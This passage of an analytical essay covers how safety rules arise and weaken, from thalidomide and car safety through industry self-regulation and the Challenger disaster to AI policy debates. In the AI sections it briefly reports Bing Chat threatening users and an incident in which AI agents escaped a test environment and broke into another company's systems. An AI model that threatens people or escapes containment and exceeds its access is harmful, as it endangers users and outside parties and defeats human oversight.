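Meanwhile, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, to severe birth defects. More than 10,000 babies were affected worldwide. The drug was not on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had refused to accept the manufacturer's evidence of safety. In July 1962, Kefauver tried to revive the bill by alerting the press to the drug's effects, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The *Washington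 Post* put Kelsey on its front page on 15 July, according to Capital & Main.

Americans then learned that the manufacturer had already given out more than 2.5 million tablets, supposedly for research. About 1,200 doctors had passed them to some 20,000 patients. At least 207 of those patients were pregnant, and 17 later reported having babies with deformities. Congress passed a revised bill that October.

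The final law required proof that a new drug worked, gave the FDA control over prescription-drug advertising, and ended automatic approval of drugs the agency had not objected to in time. Companies also had to submit plans for clinical trials and keep records of who received the drugs. Congress dropped the price and patent provisions, which had been Kefauver's main purpose. The requirement for proof that drugs work was unrelated to the thalidomide scandal that got it passed, because thalidomide was an effective sedative.

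Critics have emphasized this mismatch. Hooper and Henderson (2024) argue, in an article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, that the law would have done little or nothing to prevent the birth defects and has cost lives for six decades by reducing the number of good new drugs. They are right about the requirement to prove effectiveness. Kelsey also blocked the drug under the older law, which Congress had passed in 1938 after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people. But the American victims got thalidomide through poorly regulated trials, which the 1962 law brought under tighter control. It also removed the deadline that had put Kelsey under pressure.

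Their charge about lost drugs is harder to dismiss. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the law and 15.7 a year in the decade after it. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, and the law was meant to stop those. Others may have been valuable but too expensive to test, and *Orphans in the Market* traces the idea of "orphan" drugs, medicines that no company will develop, to the costly trials that the law required. But Greene and Podolsky (2012), in *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals*, credit the law with preparing the way for modern phased clinical trials, and the FDA used its new powers to remove most fixed combinations of antibiotics from the market. Approval counts can't show whether these benefits were larger than the loss of valuable drugs.

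### Car safety: the standards came before the scandal

By the late 1950s, American crash researchers had worked out most of what they wanted from car makers. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash as a young pilot, did research at Cornell University on why some people live through violent impacts. He treated passengers as fragile goods that needed better packaging. In a crash the car stops first, and the people inside are then hurt when they hit the steering column, dashboard or windscreen. Remedies for this "second collision" included seat belts, padded dashboards, stronger door latches and steering columns that collapse.

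Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, began hearings on car safety in 1956. He could not get general rules through Congress, but in 1964 he won a law requiring the agency that bought the government's cars to set safety standards for them. The agency published seventeen standards in 1965. Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened new hearings that year, with a young lawyer named Ralph Nader as an unpaid adviser.

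In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published that November, Nader accused the industry of knowingly selling dangerous cars, and he attacked General Motors' Corvair in the first chapter. General Motors hired private detectives, who followed Nader and questioned acquaintances about his politics and sex life. When reporters found out, the company's president, James Roche, had to apologise before Ribicoff's subcommittee on 22 March 1966. The Senate passed a vehicle safety bill 76 to 0 in June, and President Johnson signed the law in September.

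Nader was only partly responsible for the opportunity to pass a law. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes his work as having "purportedly" led to the law, and the dates justify some caution. Johnson had promised highway safety legislation in January 1966, two months before the apology. But the administration's first bill would only have allowed the government to set vehicle standards, while the final law required it to. The scandal probably did more to strengthen the bill and make the vote unanimous than to bring about the law itself.

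The years of preparation mattered most after the vote. Congress ordered the new safety agency to issue its first standards by the end of January 1967 and to base them on existing ones. The agency's head, William Haddon, was a doctor who had spent years studying crashes as a public health problem. He met the deadline with twenty standards, many of them close to the rules for government cars. An agency starting from nothing would have needed years, giving car makers time to recover their influence.

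### Counting the lives saved

In 2015 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the successor to Haddon's agency, estimated that vehicle safety technologies had saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. The estimate includes equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily, so the 1966 law was not responsible for all of the lives saved. The Center for Auto Safety, a group that Nader helped to found, put the number at 3.5 million over fifty years by assuming that the death rate per mile would have stayed at its 1966 level without the law. That figure is much too high, because the rate had been falling for decades before the law, and roads, ambulances and attitudes to drunk driving improved after it.

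The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the law had saved nobody. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, he used records from 1947 to 1965 to estimate how road deaths varied with factors such as income, speed, alcohol consumption and the number of young drivers. He then projected the death rate after 1965 without the law, and the actual rate was about the same. He reasoned that people who feel safer drive faster or less carefully, so occupants gain less protection than engineers expect and more pedestrians die.

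Suppose 1,000 crashes a year each carry a 4 percent chance of killing the driver, so that 40 drivers die. A belt that halves the risk should save 20 of them. If belted drivers take more chances and have 1,200 crashes, 24 die and the belt saves 16. The whole benefit disappears only if they have 2,000 crashes, and Peltzman's result requires an increase in crashes about that large.

Later studies found a smaller offset than Peltzman did. In 1984 Robert Crandall and John Graham found some offsetting behaviour but a clear net saving of lives. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states as they adopted seat-belt laws, and found that belt use reduced deaths among occupants without a significant rise in deaths among other people. Peltzman's data stopped in 1972, when many older cars were still on the road and most people did not wear seat belts. His finding of a total offset looks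 wrong, but he was right that engineers' estimates need checking against what drivers do.

### Disasters that changed little

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident became world news, but Birkland found that it had less concrete results than the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. People could see the oil on dead seabirds, and nobody defended it, whereas the radiation was invisible and only a small amount escaped. People had also already taken sides on nuclear power, and each side could fit the accident into what it already believed. Regulators did order many changes at power stations, and the utilities set up a body to inspect one another, so the main results came outside Congress.

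Hurricanes produce little change for a different reason. Their harm is obvious, but Birkland found no organised group of specialists asking Congress for a particular way to prevent it, so hearings were mostly about relief for victims. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers were ready with requests for research and stronger buildings.

A prepared plan is not enough either. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, senators from both parties agreed on a bill to extend background checks to more gun sales. About nine in ten people supported the idea in polls. The following April, the bill got 54 of the 60 votes it needed. In Kingdon's terms the politics stream was missing, because enough senators to block the bill had more to fear from gun owners who voted on that one issue than from a majority who mostly voted on other things.

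A larger disaster does not reliably produce a larger reform. The Deepwater Horizon well released over ten times as much oil in 2010 as the *Exxon Valdez* had, but Congress passed no comparable safety law. The House approved a bill, but the Senate never voted on it. Part of the reason may be that the 1990 Act already dealt with liability and clean-up, and the government could tighten its drilling rules without Congress.

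Nobody has a good figure for how often disasters lead to reform. Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026), in *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change*, reviewed 86 studies and found a change in policy itself, such as a new rule or programme, in 85 percent. But they had selected studies that examined a link between crisis and change, and disasters that led to no change attract fewer such studies. In some of their cases, a crisis strengthened existing policy, as when coalitions led by manufacturers reinforced it during Germany's energy crisis of 2022 and 2023. Health crises, mostly Covid-19, tended to produce minor changes, while economic crises produced more of the major ones.

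### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for a disaster means that some people get hurt first, but acting early is difficult for a reason the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments could easily change its course, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

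Leaded petrol was hard to regulate both when evidence of harm was limited and after it improved. American companies began selling it in 1923, and some doctors warned that it would poison people. In 1926 an expert committee reporting to the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban but called for more research. For the next forty years, scientists paid by the industry did most of that research. By the 1970s the government had much better evidence, but refineries and engines depended on lead, and the United States did not finish removing it from petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

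The dilemma is less severe for some products than for others. A government can take a pill off the market in days, but a car design stays on the road for a decade or more. Kelsey's case also suggests a way around the dilemma. The 1938 law required the manufacturer to supply evidence before selling thalidomide, so the FDA learned about the drug while it could still keep it off the market. This arrangement delays good drugs, however, and it works only when someone knows how to test for the danger.

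AI products fall at both ends of this range. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose files the public has downloaded.

### How much evidence should AI rules await?

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues, most of them university researchers, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that "highly committal policy" should address only risks that meet a high standard of evidence. They proposed that researchers first classify the risks, then measure how much each one exceeds the risk from existing technology, and finally draw up possible responses. Governor Gavin Newsom went further that September when he vetoed a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, saying that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence.

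In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied that the existing evidence is biased because the companies that hold most of it choose what to release. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and some give little warning. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it, and those successes made it easier for engineers to neglect the warnings. Casper and colleagues added that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries demanded more evidence to delay rules.

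Casper and colleagues base their main argument on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as ingredient bans do for food. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, and are comparable to nutrition labeling requirements. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

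They list fifteen measures of this kind, nine of which only require developers to document something, such as their risk assessments or their security and shutdown procedures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the measures, and the United States had adopted one by creating a government institute for AI safety. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, consists largely of documentation requirements like these.

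Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the article's seventeen authors, including a vice-president at Meta and founders of AI companies, had industry ties that it did not disclose. The article should have disclosed these ties, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues asked for strong evidence only for highly committal policies, and they also called for a registry of models and incident reporting, though without saying what regulators should do about either. A duty to register a model commits a government to very little. The two sides still disagree about whether to make such measures compulsory, and about what to do if the worst harm could arrive without any smaller warning. Process rules only partly address the second problem, because nobody can report near misses that do not happen. They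 also inform a government only if someone there has the time and skill to read the documents.

Casper and colleagues expect the objection that their measures would burden companies, and reply that the largest developers have already promised to take the most demanding ones. This reply is fair for those companies but less so for a smaller competitor. They also address the objection that process rules lead to stricter ones. They answer that this would happen only if the information produced by the process rules persuaded lawmakers, which they think is how evidence-based policy should work.

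### Ways to act early, and what each costs

Advocates who want a rule before the evidence is complete have several ways to make it less of a commitment.

Advocates can begin with voluntary standards. Braithwaite and Drahos found that laws more often follow a new business practice than create one, and that courts sometimes use a voluntary standard against a firm in a lawsuit, as they did with the anaesthetists' monitoring rules. But the firm that moves first can lose sales. Ford promoted padded dashboards and optional seat belts for its 1956 models while Chevrolet advertised performance, and Chevrolet sold more cars. Car makers concluded that safety doesn't sell, and Congress had to impose requirements on all of them at once.

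A threshold limits a rule to products above some size so that it doesn't cover small firms. Several AI laws base the threshold on the computing power used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power is a poor measure of danger but think it may be the only workable one until governments can evaluate models well. They argue that if a rule requires only paperwork, little is lost by applying it to a harmless model.

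Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. In a little over three years, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations to train today would need only about 10^25, and a fixed threshold of 10^26 would not cover it. Lawmakers have to keep revising the number or give an agency the power to do so.

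Disclosure duties let companies do as they like as long as they report what they do. Their weakness is that a company's written records can become evidence against it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help the other side in court. A company under a narrow duty to disclose may therefore study its risks less. They favour making the duty broad enough that keeping no records is a breach, and letting courts compare one developer's documents with another's.

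A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. Sceptics may accept a rule if they expect to review it in five years with better evidence. But opponents can then end the rule by delaying its renewal, which is much easier than repealing it, and a useful rule can lapse because lawmakers neglect to renew it. A 2015 US law that protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about cyberattacks expired at the end of September 2025, during a largely unrelated dispute over the federal budget. Congress revived it about six weeks later, but only temporarily.

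Phased dates let governments adopt a rule now and require compliance later. The Montreal Protocol originally required rich countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the 1990s. As the evidence got worse and substitutes got cheaper, governments amended it to require an almost complete end by 1996. But delay can also give opponents time to weaken or cancel a rule. In 1970 the US government ordered car makers to fit automatic crash protection, such as airbags, within a few years. The industry won repeated postponements, and in 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled the rule. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in 1983, but airbags did not become compulsory in all new cars until the 1998 models.

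## How opponents and complying companies weaken new norms

Car makers spent more than a decade openly fighting the airbag rule. Companies can also weaken a rule by accepting it and then complying in a way that changes very little. Advocates can see and answer open resistance, which mostly happens in hearings, votes and lawsuits. Weak compliance begins after advocates appear to have won, and the people responsible often believe they are obeying the rule.

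### The advantages of defending the status quo

In *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, Bloomfield (2015) calls people who defend an established norm against change "norm antipreneurs". Bloomfield argues that scholars had mostly studied norms that spread, and so had underrated the people who opposed norms that failed to spread.

A norm entrepreneur has to convince people both that the present arrangement does serious harm and that the new rule would fix it, while an antipreneur needs to win only one of these arguments. If the entrepreneur has a 60 percent chance of winning each argument, and the two are independent, the chance of winning both is 36 percent.

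Antipreneurs also start with an advantage in each argument. Bloomfield cites the political scientist Jeffrey Legro, who found that people rarely abandon an idea until it fails catastrophically, and often keep it even then if no credible replacement is ready. In the second argument, antipreneurs can point out that the new rule is unproven, that people have already invested in the old one, and that switching will be disruptive.

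Voting rules can add to these advantages. The International Whaling Commission can change its catch limits only with 75 percent of the votes, which protected the whaling countries for decades. Opponents of whaling overcame this by recruiting new members. The commission grew from 17 members in 1979 to 39 in 1982, when it voted to stop commercial whaling. The 75 percent rule then protected the ban, and Japan had to recruit members to overturn it. By 2015 the commission had 89 members, split about evenly over whaling. The whaling side would have needed about 89 new members on its side to reach 75 percent. Bloomfield's estimate of about 45 would have given it only two-thirds of the votes. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

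Clifford Bob studied international fights over gun control and gay rights and concluded that both sides use much the same tactics. Bloomfield replies that norms on these issues were not yet established internationally, and that a norm's defenders have special advantages only once it is established. The reply is reasonable, but Bloomfield relies mainly on whaling and on the debate about military intervention to stop atrocities, and does not count how often defenders win. Most safety campaigns also begin where no rule exists, so the status quo is a company's freedom to do as it likes, and the ordinary obstacles to passing a law protect it.

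### Manufactured doubt

An opponent who can't plausibly deny a problem can keep asking for more proof of it. The American tobacco industry did this for over forty years. By 1950, studies in Britain and the United States had found that lung cancer was far more common among smokers, and in 1953 researchers produced tumours on mice by painting their skin with cigarette tar. That December, tobacco executives met with a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. The next month the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer, and promised to pay for research.

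Tobacco companies could cast doubt on the evidence against smoking without faking data, because every study leaves some questions open. Surveys showed a correlation between smoking and disease, but another cause might have explained it. Experiments showed that tobacco could cause disease, but in mice. The companies' research committee paid for real science, much of it on other possible causes of disease, and publicised scientists who had doubts so that newspapers would report a controversy. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "Doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

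Delay also gave the industry time to influence the rules. In 1965 Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets and barred states from requiring a different one, an early use of federal preemption to limit a safety norm.

Sceptics who ask for more evidence may be sincere. One sign is whether they will name a result that would change their minds. Another is whether they say the same things in private, but outsiders can seldom find that out in time. Most of the tobacco companies' internal papers, for example, became public only through lawsuits and leaks in the 1990s.

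### Good reasons to oppose a safety rule

Some rules cost more than they are worth. Suppose a rule costs an industry $500 million and prevents five deaths each year, which comes to $100 million per death prevented. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at about $13 million, so the same money could probably save many more people if spent elsewhere.

A rule can also be wrong. From the 1950s many childcare experts, including Benjamin Spock, told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, partly because they feared that a baby on its back would choke on vomit. Sleeping on the front turned out to increase the risk of sudden infant death, so ignoring the advice was safer. Deaths fell by about half in several countries after campaigns in the early 1990s reversed it.

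Safety rules can entrench large firms, because much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a firm's size. Testing and paperwork that cost $1 million a year take 0.01 percent of revenue at a company with sales of $10 billion, and 10 percent at one with sales of $10 million. After Mattel recalled millions of toys in 2007, many of them for lead paint, Congress required independent laboratories to test children's products. The law allowed a manufacturer to use its own laboratory if regulators approved it, and Mattel's was approved. Small toymakers had to pay outsiders until Congress eased the rules for them in 2011. Poorer countries have made a similar objection to global labour standards, calling them a new form of protectionism, according to Bloomfield.

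Tobacco companies abused the objection that the evidence is weak, but that objection is often correct. For example, people who doubted that pulse oximeters would reduce ordinary complications were probably right, whatever their motives. Advocates who treat every sceptic as a tobacco lobbyist will miss errors in the rules they propose.

### How companies come to define compliance

Companies that lose the public argument over a new law still have to decide what complying with it means. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that these decisions eventually change the law itself. She called this legal endogeneity, because the law's meaning comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to control.

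The process starts with a vague law such as Title VII, which forbids employers to discriminate but doesn't specify what they must do to prevent discrimination. Employers respond by setting up things they can cite as evidence of compliance, such as an equal-opportunity office, a written policy or a grievance procedure. Personnel managers and lawyers recommend these to other employers, often exaggerating the risk of being sued, until a company without them looks careless. But the office may have no power over the managers who hire and promote, so those managers can carry on as before. This is symbolic compliance, in which companies appear to obey a rule without changing the conduct it targets.

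When an employee sues, the employer's lawyer shows the judge the policy. Judges have seen many such policies, so they may take its existence as a sign of a fair employer without asking whether it works. Other employers learn from the ruling that a policy offers protection, and more of them adopt one. Best, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Creative confluence*, recall that when Edelman described the theory in 1996, the law professor Linda Krieger drew it as a circle on a napkin, with the last part missing because nobody had yet tested what judges did.

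*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) reported that judges had increasingly accepted such policies as signs of compliance. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined whether this affected who won. Both studies used a sample of 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded deference when a judge had used a policy or procedure as evidence of fairness without examining whether it was adequate. In one case, a harassment policy told employees to complain first to their immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser, and did not protect them from retaliation. The judge accepted the policy, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

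Appeals judges never accepted an employer's policy without scrutiny in the sampled opinions from before 1980, but they did so in almost 30 percent of opinions by the mid-1990s. In the trial courts, the share was between 20 and 30 percent in the 1970s and 1980s and rose to over 35 percent by 1999. Each policy accepted this way reduced the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds, nearly as much as a policy that the judge had examined and found adequate. For an employee with the average 43 percent chance of at least a partial win, one policy accepted without scrutiny would lower that chance to about 20 percent.

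Judges might instead decide for the employer on other grounds and mention the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues acknowledge that written opinions can't rule this out, but they give two reasons to doubt that it explains everything. The effect was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees. It was also just as large when employers asked to win without a trial, even though judges must not draw inferences against the employee at that stage. Some employees may also never have challenged the policy, since judges mostly address the arguments that lawyers make. The study shows convincingly that employers win more often when judges don't examine their policies, but not how many cases employees would otherwise have won.

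### The 1998 harassment rulings

The Supreme Court's decision in *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* left it largely unsettled when an employer is liable for a supervisor's harassment. The Court answered that question in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries, Inc. v. Ellerth*, both decided on the same day in 1998. The employer is liable if the harassment led to a concrete penalty, such as dismissal or demotion. Otherwise, it can defend itself by proving both that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures or otherwise avoid harm (*Ellerth*, FindLaw text).

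By then 95 percent of companies already had a grievance procedure, so the Court based the defence on something nearly every employer could show. This seems to fit Edelman's theory, but the justices did not accept a policy that existed only on paper. Beth Ann Faragher, a lifeguard, won because the city had never given its harassment policy to its beach staff. Best and colleagues also report that the research group found the deference effect in claims of deliberate unequal treatment, where policies have little legal relevance, but not in hostile environment claims. The sample ended in 1999, too early to show how judges applied the new defence.

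The requirement that employees use the employer's procedures is harder to defend, because many have good reason not to complain. In one survey of federal workers, 66 percent of those who had complained said they had faced retaliation. An employee who stays silent to keep her job may therefore lose her case because she did not complain.

### What the harassment programmes did

Requiring employees to complain internally would be more reasonable if grievance procedures reduced harassment, but it is hard to measure whether they do. Among female federal workers, 42 percent reported harassment in both 1980 and 1987, and 44 percent in 1994, although most of the workforce had received training by 1987. Training might have reduced harassment while making people more likely to recognise it.

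Dobbin and Kalev (2019), in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, assessed the programmes indirectly, by the share of managers who are women. Harassment drives women out of their jobs, so a programme that works should increase that share. They followed 805 American employers from 1971 to 2002 and compared each workplace before and after it adopted a programme, allowing for other personnel policies and for trends in its state and industry.

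They conclude that grievance procedures were followed by a fall in the number of women managers, though on average the fall was statistically significant only for Asian-American women. In workplaces where women held less than 6.7 percent of management jobs, the shares of Black, Hispanic and Asian-American women all fell. Training that taught managers to notice harassment and intervene had better results. In the workplaces with the fewest women managers, it was followed by an estimated 16 percent increase in white women's share of management. Training for all employees, which usually concentrated on forbidden behaviour, was followed by a fall in white women's share.

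These findings are only suggestive. Companies may adopt a grievance procedure after a scandal or lawsuit, and that scandal or lawsuit could itself drive women away. Dobbin and Kalev also estimated the effects of three programmes on four groups of women in four types of workplace. About two of these 48 estimates would look significant by chance even if the programmes did nothing.

*The limits of using grievance procedures to combat workplace discrimination* (Narayan 2024) studies the US Postal Service, which moved complaints from phone and post to a mainly online system in November 2018. Complaints that included a sex-based allegation rose by about 40 percent, mostly in areas with good broadband. Narayan compared these areas with less connected ones and found no change in the gaps between men and women in hiring, promotion or departures. This is better evidence about the effect of more complaints,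 but not about the effect of having a procedure at all, and postal workers have a strong union. Together, the two studies give little support to the idea that a grievance procedure alone makes a workplace safer, and the evidence that it makes things worse is weaker.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, created Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained over 100 management practices but did not specify how much a company had to cut its pollution. Companies graded their own progress. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had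 never expelled a company for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the Responsible Care programme in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox took the toxic chemical releases that federal law required plants to report and weighted them by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. To compare plants of different sizes, they estimated the emissions expected from a plant of a given size in each year and branch of the industry, then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

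Firms that were dirtier than others in their branch were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. After 1990, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. Total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but the faster improvement after 1990 came mainly from firms outside the programme.

No version of King and Lenox's analysis found that Responsible Care members improved faster than non-members, which was the programme's main promise. But the study does not establish that the programme made its members worse. The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant under a stricter method that looked only at changes within each firm. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier.

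King and Lenox attribute the result to what the companies were trying to protect. A fisherman who overfishes loses fish, but a chemical company that pollutes mainly loses reputation, which a trade association can improve with publicity. Membership also made poor performers harder to tell from good ones. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes the general problems as adverse selection, where bad performers join for cover, and moral hazard, where members make less effort after joining.

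The industry later changed Responsible Care. An industry spokesman told the Duke Chronicle in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King said that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping to reform the programme.

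### Why nuclear power was different

American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit every plant, and utility executives learn how their plants compare with others. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in the early 1990s, concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

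King and Lenox give several reasons why peer pressure could work among nuclear utilities. Few companies were involved, and because government regulation limited competition between them, a utility lost little business by spending on safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, could also punish a utility that ignored its peers. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The chemical association had no comparable regulator to turn to, and antitrust law limited the penalties it could impose.

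The evidence for INPO's success is less rigorous than the evidence against Responsible Care. Every nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members for comparison, and federal regulation became stricter over the same years. Like the utilities, frontier AI developers are few, but they compete much harder, so each is more tempted to cut corners.

INPO also missed serious damage at a plant it inspected regularly. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Plant staff had seen acid deposits for years and had come to treat them as a maintenance nuisance.

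### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of warning signs the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. After earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas had damaged the rings, which the design was not supposed to allow. They analysed the damage, judged that enough margin remained and approved the next flight. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. The night before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued that the cold could make the rings fail. Managers should have required proof that it was safe to fly, but they asked for proof that it was unsafe.

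In Vaughan's account, nobody at NASA broke the rules or knowingly gambled with lives. People did the reviews properly, but the standard they applied became weaker. The normalisation of deviance therefore differs from symbolic compliance, in which conduct never changes to match the policy.

Some NASA managers put the risk of disaster on a shuttle flight at 1 in 100,000. Their mistake was partly statistical. The shuttles had completed 24 flights without disaster, but even if every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would have happened 38 percent of the time.

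Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are open to the same drift. Drawing on *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, they identify four causes:

- pressure to release products on schedule;
- treating past success as evidence of safety;
- divisions within an organisation that keep warnings from reaching the people who decide;
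- overseers who lose their independence.

Boeing employees did much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf. Barkett and colleagues compare this with AI companies that write their own safety policies, test their own models and decide whether the results allow a release. They also mention a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems.

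The comparison with Boeing is strong because the companies' policies are public and show who makes the decisions. The evidence that standards are slipping is much weaker. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters and looked for common causes, but did not examine organisations that avoided disaster under similar pressure. The July incident shows that containment failed, but not that staff had gradually come to accept weaker containment. Young industries also have few settled standards to drift from, so a researcher would have to measure each company against its own earlier promises.

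Barkett and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call their contribution conceptual and concede that companies' revisions of their AI frameworks could reflect learning as easily as drift. To tell the two apart, they propose checking whether revisions follow new safety findings or competitors' releases. If a company repeatedly relaxed its limits soon after a rival's release, with no new safety finding to justify it, that would be much better evidence of drift than any comparison with *Challenger*.

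## Why some campaigns succeed and others fail

Some campaigns win despite determined opponents and evasive companies. Explaining why requires comparing them with campaigns that lost, but most studies of norms examine only norms that spread. Finnemore and Sikkink, for example, based their account of the norm life cycle largely on women's suffrage and the laws of war. Successful campaigns are easier to study because they leave treaties, archives and participants willing to talk, while a group that gave up early may leave no record.

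### What winners alone cannot show

Looking only at successful campaigns can make a tactic seem more effective than it is. Suppose 16 of 20 campaigns that won new safety rules publicised photographs of victims, and so did 64 of 80 campaigns that failed. The rate is 80 percent in both groups, so the comparison gives no evidence that photographs helped.

| | Won | Lost | Share that won |
|---|---|---|---|
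| Used photographs | 16 | 64 | 20% |
| Did not use photographs | 4 | 16 | 20% |

Campaigns did equally well with and without photographs. The researcher mistakenly chose cases by their outcome and then tried to explain that outcome, which is a form of selection bias.

The conclusion depends on how many of the 80 failed campaigns used photographs, even if the evidence from the 20 successful ones stays the same. If only 40 of the failed campaigns had used them, campaigns with photographs would have succeeded 29 percent of the time and those without 9 percent. If 76 had used them, the figures would have been 17 and 50 percent, and photographs would have looked harmful.

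Evidence from successful campaigns alone is still enough to disprove a claim that success requires some condition. For example, a single success without visible victims disproves the claim that no campaign succeeds without them. Similarly, a single failed campaign that used a tactic disproves the claim that the tactic always works.

### How leading organisations choose their causes

Adding failed campaigns to a study doesn't remove all of the bias, because many grievances never get a serious campaign. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, the political scientist Carpenter (2011) points out that campaigners have got several weapons banned since the early 1990s but have ignored at least as many comparable ones. Carpenter compared landmines and blinding lasers, which governments had banned, with two weapons that leading organisations were not then taking up: depleted uranium, a dense metal used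 in armour-piercing shells, and autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike.

Carpenter concluded that the decisions of the best-connected organisations in a field matter more than scholars had recognised. Researchers call these organisations gatekeepers. In disarmament, they are mainly Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Campaigners had also organised against depleted uranium, so a lack of organised opponents can't explain its neglect. Duck of Minerva's *Networks in Arms* notes that campaigners against landmines had close ties to leading humanitarian organisations, partly because Human Rights Watch supported them, while opponents of depleted uranium were closer to peace and environmental groups.

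To find out how gatekeepers choose issues, Carpenter (2007), in *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks*, used focus groups to ask humanitarian practitioners who work for them about children born of wartime rape, who often face stigma and had received little attention. In a later book on Bosnia, Carpenter argued that human rights groups had organised their work around the claims of the raped women, and that this obscured the needs of the children.

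For *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), Carpenter and colleagues ran focus groups in which practitioners discussed a range of possible causes. The practitioners said they considered their own organisation, the person promoting a cause, the political climate, the nature of the issue and relations within the network of advocacy groups. When they judged particular causes, they mentioned the last two much more consistently than the rest. Relations within the network include which groups already work on a problem and whether it would compete with another cause.

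This approach has the great advantage of covering rejected causes as well as adopted ones. But people may give respectable reasons for decisions they made because of money or rivalry.

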